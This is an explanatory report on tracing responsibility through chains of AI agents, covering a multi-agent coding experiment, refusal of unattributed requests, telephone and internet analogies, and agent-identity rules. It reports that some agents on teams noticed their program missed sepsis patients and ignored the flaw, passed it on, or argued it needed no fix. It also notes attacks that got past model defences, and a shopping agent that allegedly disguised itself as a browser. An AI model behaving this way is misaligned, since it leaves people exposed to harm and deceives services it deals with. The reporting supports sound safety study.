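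The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. In the team, a manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 or less on the remaining two.

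Another language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. A team had nine chances to do each of these, but with Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than a single agent. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it, left it to another agent, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm.

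They tried several remedies. A *safety lead* was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. A *safety document* was a specification for the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting for whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

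| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes most of the gain from a safety lead but hardly any of the gain from the document. This suggests the lead helped by getting agents to check, while the document made them more cautious in their own modules. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the checking.

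Reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This is a reason to doubt that joint liability alone would make agents more careful. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment varied the agents' instructions, not what their operators stood to lose.

The safety lead was less effective in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. A lead alone improved the team's safety score by 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a lead and a document together and 12.4 for a single agent. Checking explained much less of the difference. In a third task, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead alone raised the ethics score of teams on one model above the single agent's.

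All these teams worked inside one system, where a lead could have authority over everyone's work. Reid and colleagues note that failures between different organisations' agents can be beyond any single organisation's controls. For example, the travel agency can't edit the airline's software. But if the agency had accepted liability for everything downstream, it would have good reason to compare the airline's offer with the traveller's original request before paying for the ticket.

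## Which nodes should refuse requests without a known origin

A company that has accepted liability for a booking will want to know whom the booking is for, but it can't always find out. An *unattributed request* has no verifiable link to an origin. In the flight example, the airline's agent might receive an order for an €800 ticket with valid payment details but without the traveller's token, because an agent in the chain dropped it. The airline's agent can't tell from the order whether it came from a fraudster or from an ordinary traveller whose agent runs old software.

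If every node accepts requests without a known origin, signed handovers achieve little, because anyone who wants to hide can omit the signatures. Some node has to refuse these requests at least some of the time. The duty to refuse could fall on every relay, the *entry node* (the first node to admit the request), or the final node.

### Three places to put the duty

The case for making every relay refuse has three premises:

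1. A relay can cheaply check whether a request arrives with a valid record.
2. A missing record is easiest to restore close to where it went missing.
3. If every relay refuses, an unattributed request gets no further than the next hop.

Relays can block requests without a known origin only if every relay refuses them. Suppose a sender can reach *m* relays, any of which could take the request to the airline, and each refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − *r*<sup>*m*</sup>. If each relay refuses with probability 0.9 and the sender tries 20 of them, the request gets through 88% of the time. An agent can make 20 attempts in seconds, and a relay that refuses loses the fee to one that accepts.

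The case for the entry node is different:

1. The entry node deals with the origin directly, so it can find out who the origin is.
2. Later nodes can't recover what the entry node failed to record.
3. One check at the entrance can therefore replace a check at every hop.

This argument leaves out whether the entry node has any reason to check. The sender chooses the entry node and usually pays it, while a bad request harms someone further along the chain. A fraudster can also run an entry node.

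For the final node, the premises are:

1. The request has no outside effect until the final node acts.
2. For some actions, only one node can act.
3. The final node knows what the action is, so it can judge how much harm a mistake would do.

Only the traveller's bank can move money out of the traveller's account, so its refusal stops the transfer. An airline's refusal is less effective, since another airline on the same route might accept the order. A final node's refusal is therefore decisive only if the sender has no substitute for it. The final node is also the furthest from the origin, and it will turn away legitimate requests whose records were lost on the way.

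### What strictness costs

Suppose each hop preserves the record with probability *q*, independently of the other hops. The record then survives *n* hops with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* = 0.9 and five hops, this is 59%, so a strict final node turns away 41% of honest requests. The table shows this share for other values.

| Chance that a hop preserves the record | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
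|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |

To turn away at most 1% of honest five-hop requests, a final node needs each hop to preserve the record 99.8% of the time.

Strict relays would stop the same 41%, because the next node would refuse whenever a record went missing. But that node would refuse one hop after the loss, so the operator that lost the record would find out immediately. A strict final node refuses only after all the relays have done their work, and it may be unable to identify which hop lost the record.

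The disruption caused by refusals also depends on why records go missing. If the losses are random glitches, the traveller's agent can try again, and at least one of two attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If a tenth of operators don't support the records, retrying a failed chain will fail every time. The traveller's agent then has to find other operators, which at least gives those that don't support the records a reason to start.

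A missing record is also weak evidence of bad intent when records are often lost. Suppose 1% of 10,000 five-hop requests are malicious and carry no record. With *q* = 0.9, a strict final node refuses the 100 malicious requests and about 4,050 honest ones, so only 2.4% of the requests it refuses are malicious. With *q* = 0.99, it refuses about 485 honest ones, and the malicious share rises to 17%. Strictness is therefore most disruptive and least informative at the start, when few operators preserve records, but operators have little reason to preserve them until somebody starts refusing requests without them.

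### Filtering at the edge of the internet

On the internet, the entry node is responsible for refusing packets with forged source addresses. BCP 38 (short for "Best Current Practice"), a recommendation from 2000, says each network should drop packets from its customers if the source address doesn't belong to those customers. An internet provider knows which addresses it has assigned, so it can check this accurately. A network in the middle usually can't, because packets from almost any address might legitimately pass through it.

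Even a relay in the middle of a path can recognize some forged addresses, because certain ranges are reserved for private networks and should never appear as a source on the public internet. *Martians Among Us* (2025) looks for packets with such addresses and notes that network operators often overlook them in their filters. Some of these packets come from misconfigured equipment, not attackers, but any relay could drop them without knowing anything about the sender. That operators often miss them anyway is a poor sign for a rule that depends on every relay making an effort.

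CAIDA, an internet research group in California, runs *Spoofer*, a project that measures whether networks filter out packets with forged addresses. Volunteers install a program that sends such packets from inside their network and checks whether they get out. Each month, CAIDA sends operators' mailing lists a report that names the networks that failed.

The reports show that public naming can fail to produce a fix for most of a decade. According to CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), the network ACS-INTERNET first let forged addresses out in September 2016 and still did so nine years later. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it among six networks in the United States and Canada that appeared to have fixed the problem that month. In the Netherlands, CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NLNOG for Feb 2026* (2026) lists a network that first failed a test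 in March 2017 and failed again in February 2026. The reports cover only networks that volunteers happened to test, so they don't give the share of all networks that filter.

The main reason is probably that the network that filters takes on the work and risk, while the benefit, fewer attacks, goes to others. It has to configure and maintain the filters, and it might cut off a customer with an unusual but legitimate setup. Customers, insurers or regulators could reward networks that filter, but they would need to know which ones do. CAIDA points out that nobody can audit this from outside a network, so the test program has to run inside.

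A node that receives an agent's request can see whether the signed record is missing, whereas a packet with a forged address looks like any other packet. The airline could therefore count how many of the agency's requests arrive without records and, if there are too many, charge the agency more or stop dealing with it. The airline can't detect false records this way.

### Signed telephone calls

Telephone companies have tried to make missing and weak records of a call's origin visible. A fraudster can make a call display a bank's number, and the call may pass through several companies before it reaches the victim. Since 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission has required most telephone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks. The company that puts a call onto the network signs a record containing its own name, the caller's number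 and one of three levels of confidence. The record travels with the call, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature.

The levels come from an industry standard that the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes to write into law. The last column gives the share of calls at each level that were robocalls, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and gathers its figures from hundreds of telephone companies that use its products.

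| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Rough equivalent for an agent's request | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | The entry node knows the traveller and has verified the permission | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to use the number | The entry node knows the traveller only | 3.8% |
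| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | A relay knows only which agent sent the request | 7.8% |

Robocalls are almost five times as common at level C as at level A, so the levels are somewhat informative. But a company that refused every level C call would block about 92 other calls for every eight robocalls. Some of those other calls would come from people who rely on intermediaries. Convo, a service that connects deaf callers through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its telephone company planned to mark its users' calls as level C.

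Level A is also less reliable than it sounds, because the signing company chooses the level. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 robocalls with a faked number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance of being entitled to use the numbers. According to TransNexus, among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, 71% of calls had level A in August 2026. One company told the FCC that telephone companies earn money for the volume of calls they carry, not for their integrity. This gives the entry node a conflict of interest that signing doesn't remove.

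Coverage has improved but is far from complete. The share of calls that arrived with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, then rose to 54.8% by August 2026, the highest TransNexus has recorded. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), which uses another vendor's figures, reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Older telephone networks can't carry the signatures, so a call loses its signature if any part of its route is too old. This happens to legitimate calls, but TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) also raises the suspicion that some companies choose such routes to "launder their identity".

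A rule that refused all unsigned calls would have blocked about 45% of the calls in TransNexus's August data. The FCC's narrower proposal of May 2026 would require relays and delivering companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly from another internet-based network, where a signature should be present. They would not block calls from older networks, calls to emergency services or the 988 crisis line, or other public safety calls. Companies that bring in calls from abroad could still accept unsigned ones.

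The FCC asks whether fraudsters would respond by moving to older networks. It therefore also proposes to ban companies from deliberately choosing a route that removes signatures, and to make each relay sign any call that arrives from an older network. This signature would be level C, which identifies the relay but gives no information about the caller. As an alternative to blocking, the FCC asks whether a company that accepts an unsigned call should have to add the name of the company that delivered it. An agent system could likewise let an unattributed request continue with a signed note of who delivered it.

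### Tracing calls and cutting off companies

Telephone companies can also trace a call without a signature. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) defines *traceback* as the process of tracing suspected illegal robocalls to where they started. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, does this one hop at a time:

1. The group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company it came from.
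2. That company has 24 hours to answer from its own records.
3. The group asks the company it named the same question, and continues until it reaches the company whose customer placed the call, the company that brought the call in from abroad, or a company that doesn't cooperate.

If each company answers with probability 0.9, a five-hop trace succeeds only 59% of the time. A failed trace takes up some of an investigator's time, but it doesn't block honest callers, whose calls have already gone through. The group also knows the name of the company where the trace stopped, because the previous company supplied it. If a token loses its record, there may be no similar clue to where that happened.

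Traceback has exposed signatures that pointed to the wrong company. In TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, the company that originated the call had signed it in only 65% of traces. In some cases, the company that signed the call wasn't in its path.

Telephone companies have reason to answer traceback requests, because the FCC can remove them from its Robocall Mitigation Database, and other telephone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC removed eight companies in November 2026 after they ignored several requests, and gave all others two days to block their calls. *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (tlp.law, 2026) reports that Belthrough was removed because it had promised, under penalty of perjury, to help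 investigators and then didn't.

This duty falls on every relay, but unlike the one described earlier, it doesn't require a relay to know who the caller is. A relay only has to check that its neighbour is on the list, and the neighbour stays on the list by being able to say, when asked, where its calls came from. The rule is hard to avoid because the FCC can order every company in the country to block the same offender. It also applies to far fewer parties than a check on callers would, since the list had 10,872 companies in April 2026, while the United States had 471 million telephone connections.

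It is less clear how well the rule works. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its list since January 2025, but it removed over 1,200 of them at once that August for failing to correct deficient paperwork (FCC, 2025). An earlier group of 185 had all appeared in traces, as the source of a call, its point of entry from abroad, or a company that didn't respond. Robocalls still made up 3.2% of calls in TransNexus's August 2026 figures. The FCC complains that some companies keep accepting calls from neighbours despite clear evidence against those neighbours. It wants companies to collect details of their neighbours' owners, partly so that offenders can't return under new names. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed stricter conditions for entering and staying on the list.

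### Relays that don't know the origin by design

Tor is a network of volunteers' computers that hides who is visiting a website. The user's software picks three relays and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the request next:

- The entry relay knows the user's internet address but not the website.
- The middle relay knows only the other two relays.
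- The exit relay knows the website but not the user.

The website receives the request from the exit relay's address. No single relay could reconstruct the chain, even under a court order, but someone watching both ends may be able to match the timing of the traffic.

Tor couldn't exist if every relay had to refuse requests without a known origin. Criminals would lose it, but so would journalists' sources, people under censorship and patients looking up an illness. People who use agents have similar needs. For example, a traveller may not want an employer to hear about a job interview.

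In practice, Tor requests are refused at the edge of the network, by the exit relay or the destination website. An exit relay's operator can block certain kinds of traffic, and the default settings block the port that servers usually use to send each other email, because spammers would abuse it. Websites can also recognise and refuse Tor traffic, because the addresses of exit relays are public. Wikipedia lets Tor users read articles but normally doesn't let them edit, though trusted editors can apply for an exemption. It therefore accepts unattributed requests for harmless actions but requires an established account for changes that other people will see.

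Tor also shows how sharing a relay can harm honest users. A website that blocks an exit relay because of one vandal also blocks everyone else who uses it. The website can't ask the relay's operator to deal with the vandal, because the operator can't tell which user it was. An agent relay could avoid this by using accountable pseudonyms, which would let it block one user without learning or revealing their name.

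### Karp's objection to limits on delegation

A node could refuse requests that have passed through too many agents, instead of refusing those with missing records. A permission might forbid further delegation, limit the number of hops or restrict who may receive it. Simple Public Key Infrastructure, a standard for permissions from the 1990s, already included a "do not delegate" setting.

Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that such limits destroy the attribution they are supposed to protect. His argument has four steps:

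1. Whoever sets a limit can't know how other organisations do their work. A limit of three hops may suit everyone today and fail tomorrow, when one company adds a security check that takes another hop.
2. People who hit a limit still have a job to do.
3. They get round it by sharing their own credentials or by forwarding requests under their own name.
4. Several parties then act under one credential, so nobody can tell them apart, and each has all the permissions of the credential's owner.

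In his example, someone holds permission to read and change a database, and that permission has already been delegated through the maximum number of hops. They want to run a search with a program they only half trust. The safer choice would be attenuation, which here means giving the program permission only to read, but the limit forbids another hop. So they may give the program their own credential instead, which also lets it change the database in their name.

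Karp recommends asking people not to delegate, or to delegate only according to a policy, instead of blocking them. Anyone who breaks the policy gives a reason, and the system records the exception. He expects most people to comply unless doing so stops them from working, and the log would show where the policy needs to change. He bases this on years of consulting and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Many organisations already run their agents on shared keys, even without a limit on hops that would give them a reason to.

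One reply is that shorter chains lose fewer records. With *q* = 0.9, a record survives three hops 73% of the time, compared with 59% for five. But the hop limit helps only if it shortens the chain. If an agency shares credentials to make a five-hop job appear as three hops in the record, the final node receives a record that looks complete but is false, which is worse than one with a visible gap.

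Engineers can also make credentials harder to share, for example by tying a token to a key that can't leave one machine. But as Karp points out, the token's holder can still forward other people's requests through that machine, so the final node receives a valid request that doesn't reveal who is behind it. The final node can still identify whose machine sent the request. If the rules make the token's holder answerable for everything they forward, the injured party has someone to claim from, although the record doesn't show who did the work.

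A stronger reply is that Karp's alternative relies on people who mostly want to follow the rules. A fraudster doesn't, and an agent can generate a convincing reason for an exception with almost no effort. The log also helps only afterwards, which is too late if the exception was an irreversible payment. For such actions, a hard limit may be worth the workarounds it causes, though it probably isn't for a database search.

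His objection applies less directly to a node that requires a record of every hop but doesn't limit the number of hops. A company can add a security check without breaking anything, as long as the check signs its handover. But the incentive he describes remains. An agency that loses 41% of its bookings to strict airlines has good reason to submit every booking under its own name, much as some telephone companies seem to route calls so that their signatures are lost. A strict final node should therefore make supplying a record easier than faking one, and offer an honest alternative to operators that can't supply one.

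### Asking for more as the harm rises

One way to soften a strict rule is to apply it only where a mistake would be serious. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, and they suggest that less trusted agents can handle tasks that need little private context.

The figures above give a rough idea of where to draw the line. Let π be the share of requests that are malicious, *H* the average harm from a malicious request and *V* the value lost when a node refuses an honest one. If malicious requests never carry a record, refusing all unattributed requests is worthwhile when

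π*H* > (1 − π)(1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>)*V*.

With 1% malicious requests, five hops and *q* = 0.9, *H* must be more than about 41 times *V*. With *q* = 0.99, the ratio falls to about five. A final node should therefore become stricter as records become more reliable, even if the risk stays the same. If half of all malicious requests carried a convincing false record, refusal would stop only the other half, and both ratios would double. This is realistic, since the FCC cites figures in which 48% of illegal calls had level A.

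Suppose an honest customer loses €20 worth of time and convenience whenever a node refuses a request. An €800 fraudulent ticket is 40 times as costly, so with *q* = 0.9 the airline is close to indifferent. A €50,000 bank transfer is 2,500 times as costly, and the bank should refuse. For a fare search, the possible harm is a fraction of a cent of computing, and refusal makes no sense. A scale for the flight example might look like this:

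| Request | What the final node could ask for |
|---|---|
| Fare search | Nothing |
| Free 24-hour hold on a seat | The name of the operator that sent the request |
| Non-cancellable ticket | A verifiable link to the origin, which can be a pseudonym |
| Large bank transfer | A signed record of every hop and fresh approval from the account's owner |

A sender who can't transfer €3,000 without a record can try to stay below the threshold by making ten transfers of €300. If the bank doesn't know where the transfers originated, it can't add them up by sender, but it can limit the total it accepts without records from each neighbour. This gives the neighbour a reason to watch for split transfers.

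Requests that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. A million fare searches can overload an airline's website, and a series of innocent questions can help an attacker prepare a fraud. The same limit per neighbour would help against the overload, but hardly against the questions. An airline, as the final node, also earns money from an €800 ticket whoever ordered it, so it may set its thresholds too low unless it has to bear the loss from fraudulent orders.

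### Treating a relay that hides its source as the origin

The other compromise lets a relay accept unattributed requests at its own risk. If something goes wrong and the relay can't name a real source, it answers for the request as if it had started it. The argument has three premises:

1. The relay chose to accept the request and could have asked where it came from.
2. No later node could have recorded this in its place.
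3. A relay that has to pay for what it can't trace will either keep records or charge for the risk.

Suppose the agency's agent earns €5 per booking, and 1% of the unattributed bookings it forwards cause a loss of €800. Each unattributed booking then costs the agency €8 on average, so it will refuse them, find out who sent them or raise its price. If the rate is 0.5%, the average cost is €4 and the agency can profitably accept them. The airline doesn't have to refuse the 41% of honest requests whose records were lost, because somebody is already responsible for each of them.

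Telephone rules have moved in this direction. An FCC rule requires a relay that receives a notice about illegal calls to report that it isn't the source and identify the company the calls came from. TransNexus' *robocall traceback* describes how the Industry Traceback Group treats companies that keep answering "not found" as uncooperative, the same category as companies that originate illegal calls.

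Some companies have responded by naming a source that doesn't exist or that has borrowed a real company's identity. The Industry Traceback Group reports that it now holds the company that named the impostor responsible (FCC, 2025). The same rule for agents would remove much of the benefit of inventing hops. The agency could blame a fake supplier, but it would be liable again if no real person or company was operating that supplier.

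The rule can be unfair to relays that did nothing wrong. In about 7% of the traces completed in 2024, companies reported that someone had broken into a customer's system and used it to make the calls. The relay could truthfully name its customer, but the customer wasn't the real source. An honest relay also needs proof if its source denies involvement. A handover record signed by both sides would provide this, so the rule gives relays a strong reason to ask for one.

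Privacy relays are a harder case. Volunteers who run Tor exit relays could never name the source of a request, so they would become liable for everything strangers did through their relays, and most would stop running them. An agent system could exempt relays that carry only low-risk requests, such as searches, or accept a pseudonym as adequate identification of the sender if a court can uncover the identity behind it.

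The relay would count as the origin only for deciding who pays. If the airline's records list the agency as the origin, they omit the fraudster, and later investigators will wrongly blame the agency for the fraud. The records should state that the source is unknown and that the agency is liable.

Finally, the rule works only if the relay can pay and can't disappear. A telephone company must be on a public list, and a regulator can order it cut off within days. Nobody could issue such an order in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, so a final node would have to apply the rule itself. It could accept unattributed requests from operators with a checked identity and a deposit large enough to cover the likely loss. It should refuse unattributed requests from anyone else whenever the action is costly and hard to undo.

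## What rules on agent identity require

An airline can accept bookings only from operators with a checked identity if somebody does the checking and others accept the result. Most of the rules that deal directly with agents' identities in late 2026 are voluntary guidance, private schemes or drafts. The binding laws nearest to the subject mainly cover logs, chatbots and AI-generated content. Five questions help to compare them:

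1. What does the rule identify?
2. Does it limit how many identities one party can hold, or link them together?
3. Does it carry the origin past the first hop?
4. Who must refuse a request that doesn't comply?
5. What does it reveal about the user?

### American guidance for companies' own agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidelines that are generally voluntary for private companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, outlines a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link that action to a person's authorisation. According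 to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

The project covers agents inside companies, where the company can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources, though later work may cover agents that belong to individuals or deal with the public. In the flight example, the project could help the booking agency manage its own agents, but not decide whether to trust a stranger's agent.

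NIST took a clearer position that August in a blog post, *Back to the Future*, which recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The main aim is to prevent credential sharing. If the traveller gives an agent their airline password, the airline's log shows only the traveller. An agent that runs under the traveller's own laptop account creates the same problem, and it can also use everything else that account can reach.

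An API key doesn't prove which agent is acting, because anyone who holds the key can use it. NIST prefers short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and methods that make the sender prove possession of a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless without that key. For chains of agents, the NIST post mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for passing permissions along and narrowing them at each handover. The post doesn't require anyone to use these tokens or to refuse requests that lack them.

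Consumers' agents are harder to manage because a company has little control over what its customers run. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early phase. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Karp similarly predicted that people would get around limits on delegation when those limits stopped them from working.

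*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The posts are only advice, so an airline breaks no law by ignoring them.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that many respondents wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that a company could revoke at machine speed. The domain registrar GoDaddy proposed naming agents under internet domains. Several respondents, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that at least one layer of control should sit outside the model. Others cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. An airline should therefore check a request's credentials in ordinary software before the model reads the request,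 instead of instructing the model to reject suspicious ones.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, warned in its reply to NIST of a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed. A recommendation to give every agent its own credential may therefore take years to have much effect.

### Australia and Singapore

A Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, by Reid and colleagues, distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. One booking can pass through all three. The agency controls its own sub-agents and can assign them identities. The agency and the airline have a contract, which can specify what identification each must provide. But the traveller's agent may have found the agency on an open network where no rule applies to both. Identification is weakest at that first handover, where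 the agency is the only company that can check anything.

The study has no legal force, and neither does Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026. The framework recommends that an agent have its own identity, tied where necessary to a supervising agent, a user or a department. It also recommends recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. If the agency followed this advice, its log would show whether it made a booking for the traveller or to resell. The framework doesn't oblige the agency to pass that information to the airline.

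The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety, includes a principle of traceable identity, which isn't binding either. An accountable pseudonym is traceable, and so is an agent whose operator keeps a private list of customers, but the two differ greatly in who could trace the person behind the agent and how easily.

### What binding laws cover

**The EU AI Act** requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event logging. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

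Booking flights isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even where the logging duty applies, it covers each system separately, so two companies could each keep a complete log but share no identifier that would let an auditor match their entries. The Act also requires providers to register most stand-alone high-risk systems in a public database. The database identifies the provider and the product, but not the instance that handled a particular task or the person it acted for.

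Another duty, which still takes effect on 2 August 2026, is to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A traveller chatting with the agency's agent would have to be told that it is AI. The duty doesn't apply when that agent contacts the airline's agent, because no person is on the other side.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The bot's operator can comply by clearly disclosing that people are dealing with a bot, without naming the operator or anyone else behind it. Like the EU's duty, the law doesn't cover software that talks to other software.

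**China** has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The rules require visible labels, and also hidden data in each file that includes the name or code of the service that produced it. Platforms that distribute content must check for this data. If it is missing but a platform finds other signs that AI produced the file, the platform labels the file as suspected AI content rather than refusing it.

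If the agency's agent produced a PDF itinerary, the hidden data could show which AI service generated it, but not who asked for business class. Chinese law separately requires providers of internet access, telephone lines and messaging to verify users' identities, so investigators may be able to identify the person behind an agent through the account it used. The national system of agent credentials that He and colleagues describe would provide a more direct link, but registration is voluntary.

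### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity involves the reverse of the unattributed request, because the customer is known but the agent was allegedly hidden. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account, so Amazon knows which customer each order is for. In its complaint of November 2025, Amazon alleged that Comet hid its agent by presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had broken computer-fraud laws by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same access as the customer.

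In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge reasoned that a customer's permission to enter their account didn't amount to Amazon's permission. An appeals court put the order on hold the same month. A preliminary order reflects the judge's view of who is likely to win and doesn't finally settle the law.

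Amazon has reasonable grounds to want to recognise agents. A faulty agent can place many wrong orders quickly, and a shop that can't tell agents from people can't limit agents without also limiting people. Flanagan adds that a service might use knowing which visitors are agents to help them, for example by giving them prices and conditions in a form software can read easily.

Sellers also have a commercial reason to exclude agents. In Flanagan's example, an agent compares several sellers and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. A seller that depends on advertising loses money from such an agent even if the agent makes no mistakes. If the law requires agents to identify themselves and lets sellers refuse them for any reason, large sellers can use disclosure to keep out competitors' agents.

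Legislators could require disclosure while limiting a shop's right to refuse agents. They might let a shop block an agent that overloads its servers or repeatedly places disputed orders, but not one that merely skips advertisements. However, a shop could probably find a security reason for almost any refusal, and an outsider would struggle to show that it wasn't the real reason.

Under a disclosure duty, the airline in the flight example would know that it was dealing with an agent, and perhaps which company made it. The airline could then refuse the booking or ask the traveller to confirm it. The disclosure wouldn't show what the traveller had asked for, or which agent left out the word "cheap".

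### Signed web requests

An agent can identify itself to a website by signing its requests. Engineers at the IETF are developing a common method, often called Web Bot Auth:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own internet domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and the period for which the signature is valid, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later.
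3. The request includes a pointer to the operator's domain.
4. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides how to treat the request.

Signing automated traffic would end the kind of disguise Amazon complained of, at least for operators that take part, because websites could treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion. A signature reveals little about the user if many users' agents share the operator's key, but a separate key for each user lets websites link that user's visits.

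The signature proves that the request came from someone who controls the key for a domain. A domain costs only a few euros a year, so a fraudster can register twenty and appear as twenty operators. GoDaddy's plan to tie agents' names to domains has the same weakness unless someone also checks who owns each domain.

The signature also covers only one hop. When the agency's agent contacts the airline, it signs with the agency's key, and the signature does not identify the traveller's agent. The airline could prove that the agency requested business class, so the agency could not deny it. The traveller would still need the agency's records to show that the original request was different.

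### Agent payments

Payment networks have more power to enforce rules than standards bodies because they can decline a transaction. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, Visa approves agents, which then sign their requests to shops using much the same method as Web Bot Auth. The signed message shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and the agent can add information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent.

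Both link a purchase to a card, and the bank that issued the card has already checked who its customer is. A person with a thousand agents therefore still appears to the bank as one customer. This helps defend against Sybil attacks with little extra work, but only for agents that pay, not for those that rate hotels or search for fares.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds evidence of what the user wanted. The user signs a *mandate* stating what an agent may buy. If the user is present at checkout, they sign the final basket with its price. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price.

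The result in the flight example depends on which mandate the traveller signs:

- If the traveller signed in advance for a flight of up to €300, the €800 ticket doesn't match, and the seller or the payment company has grounds to refuse it.
- If the traveller signed only for "a cheap flight", a program can't tell whether €800 is too much.
- If the traveller signed the final basket without reading it, the mandate is evidence against them.

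The protection may also end too early. Suppose the traveller pays the agency, and the agency pays the airline from its own account. The agency is then the seller, and the mandate covers only the traveller's payment to it. The airline receives an ordinary payment from a business customer and never sees the €300 limit. To extend the protection to the second payment, the agency would have to pass the mandate on and the airline would have to check it.

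McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* that other organisations, among them FIDO, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) and the face-verification company iProov, are working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of codes that identify companies and other legal entities. Such a code would lead the traveller to a company that can pay, which an agent's own ID may not do.

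### The IETF's work on delegation

*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of online meetings in September 2026 where the IETF's OAuth group examined whether some of its old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan stresses that the group can discuss a proposal without accepting it as a standard.

A more ambitious proposal would create a working group for tracing delegation across companies. The group would define a common format for audit records and a way to pass the information that links them from one company to the next. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session to discuss the proposal. Her co-proponents were Birkholz, who designed the audit architecture with her, and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. They planned to build mostly on existing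 standards and considered only the record format entirely new.

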